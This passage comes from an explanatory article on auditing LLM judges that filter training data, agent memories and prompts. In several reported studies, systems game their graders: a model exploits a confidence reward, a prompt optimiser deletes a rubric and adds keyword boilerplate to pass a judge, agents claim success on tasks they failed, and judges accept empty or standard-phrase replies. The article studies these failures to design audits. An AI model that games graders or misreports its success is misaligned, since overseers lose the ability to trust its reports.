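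They also prove that, on a single question, the model ends up always giving its initial majority answer if that answer stays the majority and every update makes it more likely. A complete update would multiply the odds of that answer by e^(1/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the current model. The odds grow the same way in the idealised loops, but here the favoured answer is the model's own. When He and colleagues trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, using a reward for confidence, its answer switched between right and wrong on only three.

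Training on 32 or 128 problems avoided the collapse and stayed stable for 600 steps, but with 512 or more the model learned to exploit the reward. Scores on other problems improved even when He and colleagues chose 32 problems whose majority answers were nearly all wrong. They suggest that a small set changes the model's behaviour only on those problems and leaves its general reasoning intact, but this doesn't explain why other scores went up.

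A self-graded loop can also keep working if checking is much easier than solving. In the number puzzle Countdown, the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and checking a solution takes only simple arithmetic. Two small models judged their own Countdown solutions, and their true reward kept rising. Their verdicts became less accurate around step 200 but then recovered.

A few outside labels may be enough to stabilise other self-graded loops. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, true labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse, but only when the researchers chose those problems deliberately rather than at random.

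### Memories built on verdicts

An agent can repeat its judge's mistakes even if its weights don't change. Many agents store records of past tasks and retrieve similar ones as examples for new tasks. If a judge decides which records to keep, the agent can later retrieve a wrongly accepted record as an example.

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared four rules for adding records. They tested one agent that answered questions about health records, one that planned a car's path and one that identified network attacks. Each agent started with 100 or 180 records. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed correctly.

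| Records added | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| All | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Those an LLM judge accepts | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Those that are truly correct | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Storing only the records the judge accepted worked better than storing everything in all three tasks, but never as well as using the true label. In the driving task, it worked worse than adding nothing. The judge added 981 records in that task and the true label added 998, so the difference came from which records they kept. Given how rarely the driving agent succeeded, the figures imply that at least about a quarter of the judge's 981 records were failures.

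Xiong and colleagues found that agents copy a retrieved record more closely when its task resembles the new one. A wrong record therefore tends to produce another wrong output, which may also enter the memory. By the same reasoning, more than half of the records in the judge's memory for the health-records agent must have been wrong, yet that agent's accuracy nearly doubled, possibly because it retrieved four records at a time. The driving agent retrieved only one and had nothing to compare it with.

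*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports more encouraging results. Its web-browsing agent writes short lessons after each task and retrieves them for later ones. A judge first decides whether the agent succeeded, because successes become strategies to reuse and failures become warnings. On shopping tasks, the judge was right 72.7% of the time. Even so, the agent's success rate was 49.7%, compared with 39.0% without a memory.

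Ouyang and colleagues tested how much the judge's accuracy mattered by replacing its verdicts with true labels and flipping a share of them at random. Success rates were similar with 70% to 90% of the labels correct, and highest with all correct. They conclude that the method is robust to a noisy judge. But random flips contain no pattern for the memory to pick up, so the test doesn't cover a judge that repeatedly approves the same faulty method. False rejects also do more harm in this design than in an ordinary filter, because they add a warning to the memory against a method that worked.

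Agents' own claims of success are a poor basis for a memory. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), agents that reported their own completion status claimed success in 75.8% of their failures on AppWorld, a set of tasks in everyday apps. LLM judges didn't reliably catch these false claims. On tau2-bench, a test of customer-service agents, five judges with five kinds of prompt never scored above an AUROC of 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In *From Language to Action* (2026), a robot agent labelled its memories by whether it believed it had succeeded. The memories had no consistent effect on its true success rate, and the researchers suspect wrong labels were the cause.

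*Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) studies agents that score their own memories and use the scores to choose which to retrieve. It tests them on database queries, where running the query reveals the true outcome, and finds that inflated scores are a recurring risk across the models tested.

### Prompts rewritten for a score

Other loops rewrite a prompt without changing the model's weights. In Wahi's prototype, one model rated the quality of code from 1 to 5, and a second model rewrote the first one's instructions and kept the version whose ratings came closest to the reference ratings. As described earlier, this loop deleted the judge's rubric and counted the result as an improvement. Every component worked as designed, and only a human audit caught the mistake.

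In another of Wahi's loops, the optimiser worked on an agent that reviewed contracts. A judge compared the agent's explanations with those of human reviewers and gave too much weight to certain keywords. The optimiser made the agent begin every explanation with a standard passage full of those words. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent got no better at finding faulty clauses. The optimiser had no information about the keywords and arrived at the passage by trying changes and keeping those that scored well.

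Four rounds of changes to the judge's code-quality rubric didn't improve its agreement with the reference ratings. Exact agreement went from 25 of 54 code directories to 23. Asking the judge to explain itself before giving a score, without changing the rubric, raised it to 28. These differences are small, and a model had produced 39 of the 54 reference ratings.

Wahi's later system adds mechanical checks and tests each change on cases that the optimiser never sees. On the largest set, which had 100 contracts, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the cases used for optimisation and by 10.5 points on the 19 held back. Wahi takes this as evidence that the improvement generalises. It suggests that the optimiser hadn't just memorised its cases, though 10.5 points is only two contracts. But an LLM judge graded both groups, so a trick that fooled the judge would have raised both pass rates.

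## How can a judge-based filter be audited?

When the same LLM judge grades both the training outputs and the held-out ones, only labels that don't come from the judge can expose a trick that fools it. An audit adds such labels to a small random sample of the outputs the filter accepted and rejected.

### Sampling both sides

Suppose the imaginary judge has filtered 10,000 outputs with a base rate of 30%, accepting 4,800 and rejecting 5,200. A team could audit it as follows.

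1. Draw 200 accepted and 200 rejected outputs at random, and record each output's chance of selection, here 1 in 24 and 1 in 26.
2. Shuffle the 400 together, hide the verdicts and have someone competent label each output by a written criterion.
3. Count each accepted output in the sample as 24 outputs and each rejected one as 26.
4. Calculate precision and both error rates from the weighted counts, with intervals.

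On average, the audit would find about 87 wrong outputs among the accepted and 12 correct ones among the rejected.

| | Found in the audit | Weight | Estimate for all 10,000 | True number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, correct | 113 | 24 | 2,712 | 2,700 |
| Accepted, wrong | 87 | 24 | 2,088 | 2,100 |
| Rejected, correct | 12 | 26 | 312 | 300 |
| Rejected, wrong | 188 | 26 | 4,888 | 4,900 |

| Measure | Estimate | 95% interval |
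|---|---|---|
| Precision | 56.5% | 50% to 63% |
| False-accept rate | 29.9% | 27% to 33% |
| False-reject rate | 10.3% | 6% to 17% |
| Base rate | 30.2% | 27% to 34% |

The false-reject rate is the least certain relative to its size, because it depends on only 12 outputs. A team that cares about false rejects should label more of the rejected outputs.

The weights barely matter here because the judge accepted almost half of the outputs, but they matter a great deal for a filter that accepts few. The strict judge from earlier accepts 65% of correct outputs and 5% of wrong ones, so at a base rate of 10% it accepts only 1,100 of 10,000 outputs. An audit of 200 accepted and 200 rejected outputs would find about 118 correct outputs among the accepted and 8 among the rejected. Without weights, the false-reject rate would appear to be 8 of 126, or 6%, instead of 35%, and the false-accept rate would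 appear to be 30% instead of 5%.

*From Procedures to Permissions* sampled 100 trajectories at random from the unfiltered set, so the sample needed no weights and included both trajectories the filter accepted and trajectories it rejected. A second model labelled them. If a person had labelled them blind instead, the sample would have given a rough estimate of the judge's error rates.

### Why auditing the accepted outputs isn't enough

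Checking only the accepted outputs, which are the ones the model will learn from, is enough to measure precision but can't reveal false rejects. Because the judge accepted every output in such an audit, its acceptance rate would appear to be 100% for both correct and wrong outputs.

Medical researchers have long had the same problem with screening tests. Patients who test positive usually get a definitive examination, such as a biopsy, while most who test negative don't. *Partial Verification Bias Correction Using Inverse Probability Bootstrap Sampling* (Arifin and Yusof, 2022) calls the resulting distortion partial verification bias.

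*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example with 500 patients. A scan looks abnormal in 100 of them, and 75 of these have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the patients with biopsies, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But only a tenth of the patients with normal scans had a biopsy, so the scan probably missed about 50 cancers, not 5. Scaling up the abnormal scans in the same way gives about 67 detected cancers, so the scan detected only about 57% of all cancers. The same correction raises the share of healthy patients with normal scans from 58% to 91%.

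The usual correction multiplies the share of outputs with each verdict by the share of correct labels within it. For the imaginary judge's audit, the share of correct outputs accepted is

0.48 × 0.565 / (0.48 × 0.565 + 0.52 × 0.06) = 0.90

which is the same result as the weights give. It is valid only if, among outputs with the same verdict, correct and wrong ones are equally likely to get a label. Random selection guarantees this. A team that looks through the rejected outputs and labels the promising ones loses that guarantee.

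The correction also becomes unstable when the audit finds very few errors. If the 40 biopsies had found one missed cancer instead of two, the scan's estimated success rate would have been 87% instead of 77%. Cronin and Vickers also simulated a screening programme with 5,000 participants and drew five sets of patients for follow-up, each containing between zero and four of the missed cases. The corrected accuracy score (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) ranged from 0.55 to 0.85, although the true value was 0.75.

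For the imaginary judge, a sample of 40 rejected outputs would contain only about two correct ones. It would have a 9% chance of containing none, which would lead the team to conclude that the judge makes no false rejects. A sample of 200 would contain about 12 correct outputs. That count would also vary, but finding 8 or 16 would change the estimated false-reject rate only to 7% or 13%.

### Two audits of real filters

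Cho and Lee (2026), in *RARE*, audited both the items their LLM filters accepted and the items they rejected. They were building a test of document retrieval from company reports, patents and laws, and used GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, to remove unusable facts and later flawed questions. For each filter, researchers checked 120 items that had passed and 120 that hadn't, using the same criteria as the model.

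| | Passed items that were bad | Discarded items that were good |
|---|---|---|
| Filter for facts | 8 of 120 | 51 of 120 |
| Filter for questions | 12 of 120 | 59 of 120 |

About 7% of the facts that passed were bad, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 13%. Cho and Lee emphasise a lower figure of 4.2%, which is the 20 bad items that passed divided by all 480 items in the audit, including the 240 that had been discarded. Among the 240 that passed, 8.3% were bad.

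The 51 good facts among the discarded ones are easy to misread. They suggest that about 42% of what the filter discarded was good. They don't mean that the filter loses 42% of good facts, or 31%, which is their share of the 163 good facts in the audit. That 31% depends on the decision to check equal numbers from each side. In the full data, 57% of facts passed. After reweighting, discarded good facts make up about 18% of all facts and accepted good ones about 53%, so the filter loses about 26% of good facts. It also lets through about 13% of bad ones, compared with 10% before reweighting. (Cho and Lee also sampled equally from the three subject areas, but the pass rates were so similar that this makes little difference.)

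Losing a quarter of the good facts is acceptable when a team can easily extract more, and Cho and Lee preferred a strict filter. The same loss could matter more in training data if the discarded facts were mostly of one kind.

*Building and Auditing Chemical Datasets with LLMs* (2026) describes a dataset about breaking down PET plastic that language models extracted from scientific articles. An LLM judge and a simpler rule-based grader checked the records. Human reviewers then examined all 51 records on which the two graders disagreed, all 12 that both had flagged, and a random 49 that both had accepted. The reviewers agreed with the judge on 96 of these 112 records (85.7%), but the figure could be very different for a sample chosen another way.

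All 49 jointly accepted records were correct, so the judge's 16 errors were all among the other 63. If the reviewers had checked 490 jointly accepted records and found them all correct, agreement would have been 97% for the same judge. Oversampling disputed records helps find errors, but the overall rate must then be weighted to correct for the oversampling. Finding no errors in 49 records is compatible with an error rate of up to about 7% among jointly accepted ones.

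### Errors that an average hides

A random audit gives little information about rare kinds of question. If a kind makes up 1% of the rejected outputs, a sample of 200 will contain about two examples. The capitals of former states were lost because of 11 false rejects in a training set of 750 questions, and a modest audit could easily miss so few.

The judge has already given a verdict on every output, so a team can compare rejection rates across question types without any labels. The team can then sample more outputs from the types with unusual rates, recording their higher chance of selection so that the overall figures can be adjusted for it.

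Zhang tested a similar check for rules. Before training, the check counted how many of an untrained model's programs passed each task's original tests but failed the extended ones. Tasks with more of these programs later gave more reward to false accepts (a rank correlation of 0.80). According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of these false accepts. An audit of every task can therefore show which tasks to fix first, although Zhang's labels came from the extended tests, which were often wrong themselves.

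An audit also goes out of date when the model changes, so a team that repeats the loop has to draw a new sample from the current model's outputs each round. Two audits of 200 accepted outputs each can detect a change in precision of about 10 points. Smaller changes could easily be due to chance.

A random sample of current outputs can't reveal weaknesses that those outputs don't trigger. To look for such weaknesses, a team can send the judge obviously worthless outputs, such as an empty answer, a lone colon or a standard opening phrase. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Llama-3-70B accepted such replies 81% of the time on average, Qwen2.5-72B 67% and GPT-4o 15%. These checks require almost no labeling because every acceptance is an error.

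### Paired tests

A judge can appear to catch faults that it cannot see. In Mohammadi's test of the simulated customer-support agent described earlier, four types of planted fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the customer's request and that reply still flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the type.

This judge couldn't tell these faulty runs from their faultless originals because it received exactly the same text for both. It responded only to the situation, flagging 33 of the 50 faultless runs that involved refunds or already refunded orders and none of the other 50. The types of fault that Mohammadi could plant only where a refund was due therefore seemed easiest to catch.

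A paired test removes this illusion. The team takes a correct output, plants one fault in it, and gives the judge both versions. The score, which Mohammadi calls paired discrimination, is the share of faulty versions the judge rejects minus the share of originals it rejects. It resembles Youden's J, but each faulty output has a matching correct one, so a judge's general tendency to reject outputs on some topic cancels out.

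Pairs also make small tests more informative, because only pairs with two different verdicts count. If a judge rejects only the faulty version in 20 pairs and only the original in 5, an exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.004. The test calculates how often 25 fair coin flips would split at least that unevenly.

Sorting faults by severity doesn't replace pairing. The judge that saw only the reply flagged 84% of the faults that changed the outcome and 45% of those that didn't. After pairing, its discrimination was 39 points for the first group and 5 for the second, and all of it came from the two types of fault that changed the reply.

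Pairing also showed that the better judge, which checked every step, rarely flagged invented promises in the reply, although it caught every fault that left the reply unchanged. Mohammadi used four such promises. The judge flagged one, about a voucher, all 8 times it appeared, but flagged the other three only once in 42 runs. In one case it approved a reply that claimed to have cancelled a subscription that wasn't in the record.

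The same judge flagged none of the 100 faultless runs, which is consistent with a true false-positive rate of up to 3.6%. If 5% of real runs were faulty, anywhere from 55% to 100% of its flags could be correct.

Planted faults may also be easier to catch than real ones. When a language model drove the agent for 60 runs, a rule-based checker flagged 13, all because the agent stopped too early. In a later version of the test, the step-checking judge flagged only 6 of these 13, compared with 44 of 50 planted early stops. Paired tests therefore show what a judge can detect, but a random audit is still needed to measure how often it errs in practice.

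### Agents with different kinds of runs

Judges may make more mistakes on an agent's long runs than on its short ones. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of three judges on AgentRewardBench, a set of web-browsing runs with expert labels. Among the shortest third of runs, the judges accepted 84% to 88% of the successful ones, but among the longest third they accepted only 18% to 48%. Length may not be the cause, since longer runs may also involve harder tasks.

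A judge's average error rates, measured on one agent's runs, can give a badly wrong pass rate for another agent whose runs are longer. In a simulation with four agents, Ameur and colleagues used the Rogan–Gladen formula to correct every agent's pass rate with the same two error rates. The corrected rates were off by up to 24.5 points and never put all four agents in the right order in 250 repeats.

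Their protocol, published in November 2026, audits a random sample of each agent's own runs. A model first predicts each run's chance of success from the judge's verdict and from features such as length. The labels then correct the predictions:

estimate = average over all runs of [prediction + (label − prediction) / chance of audit]

The second term applies only to audited runs and is zero for the rest. If each run has a 12% chance of being audited, each audited run's correction counts for about eight runs. The estimate is right on average even if the predictions are poor, because the audits measure the predictions' error. PPI++ is similar, but this version also allows some runs to have a higher chance of being audited than others. In the four-agent simulation, it reduced the largest bias to less than 0.3 points.

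Ameur and colleagues also estimated the judge's error rates separately for 48 kinds of run, defined by length, type of task and number of tool calls. With 600 calibration labels, the kinds with enough labels covered only 21% of the new runs. With 4,800 labels, they covered 80%, but the average error was still 7.7 points. Auditing a random 12% of the new runs gave an average error of about 2 points. Choosing runs whose outcome was harder to predict added little, because a uniform random audit had only about 8% more variance than the best possible choice.

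A team may also want to check results as labels arrive and stop once the answer looks clear. Ordinary 95% intervals are unreliable for this because each extra look is another chance for the interval to miss the true value. When Ameur and colleagues recalculated ordinary intervals after every run, up to 3,000 runs, every interval contained the true success rate in only 53.5% of simulations.

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that stays valid however often someone checks the results. For each possible success rate, the method places imaginary bets against that rate, starting with a stake of 1. If that rate is true, the bets are fair, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The interval contains every rate whose stake is still below 20. In 99.5% of the simulations, the intervals contained the true rate throughout, but they were wider than ordinary confidence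 intervals.

The guarantee holds only if the agent doesn't change and the tasks are drawn independently. A team that filters a model's outputs during training therefore has to start a new sequence after each round.

If a team has no labels for some kinds of run, the protocol gives a range for the success rate. In one example, calibration covered 80% of an agent's runs, and successes among these made up 44.5% of all runs. The other 20% might all be failures or all be successes, so the true success rate is between 44.5% and 64.5%. The actual rate was 52.5%. Assuming that the judge treated long runs like short ones gave an estimate of 43.1%, which is below the range.

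The protocol has so far been tested only in simulations, not on live judges. The lack of live testing matters less for the random audit than for the other corrections, because the audit's validity depends on how the team selects runs rather than on how the judge behaves.

### Does a panel of judges help?

Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine leading models from seven companies on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. For each question, 100 people gave labels, and the majority label counted as the correct answer.

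Kohli measured how strongly the judges' errors were correlated and converted this into a number of effective votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)·φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a φ of 0.391, the result is 2.18. As k grows, the result approaches 1/φ, so even an unlimited number of similar judges would provide only about 2.6 votes.

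The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of questions, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On three other datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. Choosing judges from different companies made little difference, and asking them to reason before answering made their errors slightly more alike.

When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% otherwise. A filter that requires unanimity can therefore raise precision, but it discards most of the data, since the judges agreed on only 319 of the 1,000 questions. The gain is also much smaller than it would be with independent judges of the same quality, who would have been wrong on about 0.02% of unanimous verdicts instead of 9.1%.

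People disagree on many of Kohli's questions, which may make the judges look more alike than they would on questions with clear answers. The panel did only slightly better, with 2.67 effective votes, on the questions where at least 80% of people agreed.

Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, report better results from combining judges. They used 33 judges and other scoring models to choose the best of many answers to each question. The combined models chose a correct answer up to 11.2 points more often when weighted by quality than when their scores were averaged equally.

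The two results are compatible because the sets of models differed. The 33 models varied greatly in quality, so giving less weight to bad ones helped. Kohli's nine judges all had error rates between 28% and 36%, and even weights based on the true labels raised the panel's accuracy by only 0.2 points. Good weights also require many labels. With labels for 1% of the data, the advantage of ordinary weighting disappeared, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues estimated the weights from patterns of agreement. Their method assumes that the models err independently once it is known whether an answer is correct, which was not true of Kohli's judges.

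A panel of judges is also a poor substitute for an audit. Ameur and colleagues simulated three judges and used their verdicts to estimate success rates without any labels. As the judges' errors became more alike, the average error in the estimates rose from 0.9 to 3.4 points. With a random audit of 10% of runs, the average error stayed at or below 1 point.

### Combining a judge with a rule

Another remedy is to combine the judge with a rule, in either of the two ways described earlier. Letting the rule veto the judge's accepts can only reduce false accepts and increase false rejects. Consulting the judge only on the rule's rejections has the opposite effects.

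How much each arrangement helps depends on whether the judge and the rule make the same mistakes. Suppose a test suite accepts 20% of wrong programs and rejects 5% of correct ones. The table shows the results of combining it with the imaginary judge. In the last column, the judge tends to accept the same wrong programs as the tests. It accepts 80% of the wrong programs that pass the tests and 17.5% of those that fail, which is still 30% of wrong programs overall.

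| Filter | Correct programs rejected | Wrong programs accepted, independent errors | Wrong programs accepted, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests alone | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| Judge alone | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| Tests can veto the judge | 14.5% | 6% | 16% |
| Judge reviews the tests' rejections | 0.5% | 44% | 34% |

If the judge and the tests make independent errors, the judge's veto removes most of the programs that the tests wrongly accept, but if they share errors, it removes only a fifth of them. Their separate error rates don't show which case applies, so a team has to audit the combined filter.

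An audit should separately sample the outputs that a judge rescues from a rule's rejections. At a base rate of 30% and with independent errors, the imaginary judge would rescue 135 correct programs and 1,680 wrong ones from 10,000, so 93% of the rescued programs would be wrong. Gupta and Joshi note that the small judge in *TinyV*, which reviews only a rule's rejections, improved a trained model's scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points and added 6% to the time per training step, but its false-accept rate is unreported. The improvement suggests that the rate was low on those maths problems, but a team using such a judge on other outputs would need to measure it.

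When a rule can veto the judge, an auditor can check whether the rule is discarding correct work by separately sampling the outputs that the judge accepts and the rule rejects.

### What to report

Gupta and Joshi recommend what studies of imperfect verifiers should report. Much of their list concerns reinforcement learning, so the table keeps only the items needed to audit a filter. It also adds precision and the sampling design, which their list omits.

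| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Judge | The model, version, prompt and threshold, what the judge sees, the unit it grades and the length limit on its replies |
| Invalid verdicts | How many there were and whether the filter kept or dropped those outputs |
| Labels | Who or what assigned them, by which criterion, and how many were wrong when someone checked them |
| Sample | The number of accepted and rejected outputs audited, and each output's chance of selection |
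| Error rates | Precision, false-accept rate and false-reject rate, with intervals, on the current model's outputs in the first and last rounds |
| Patterns | Error rates for each kind of question, and the results of paired tests |
| Worthless outputs | The share of empty or meaningless answers that the judge accepts |
| Trained model | Its score under the trusted label beside its score from the judge, over several training runs |
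| Data | The outputs, verdicts, labels and code, so that others can repeat the audit |
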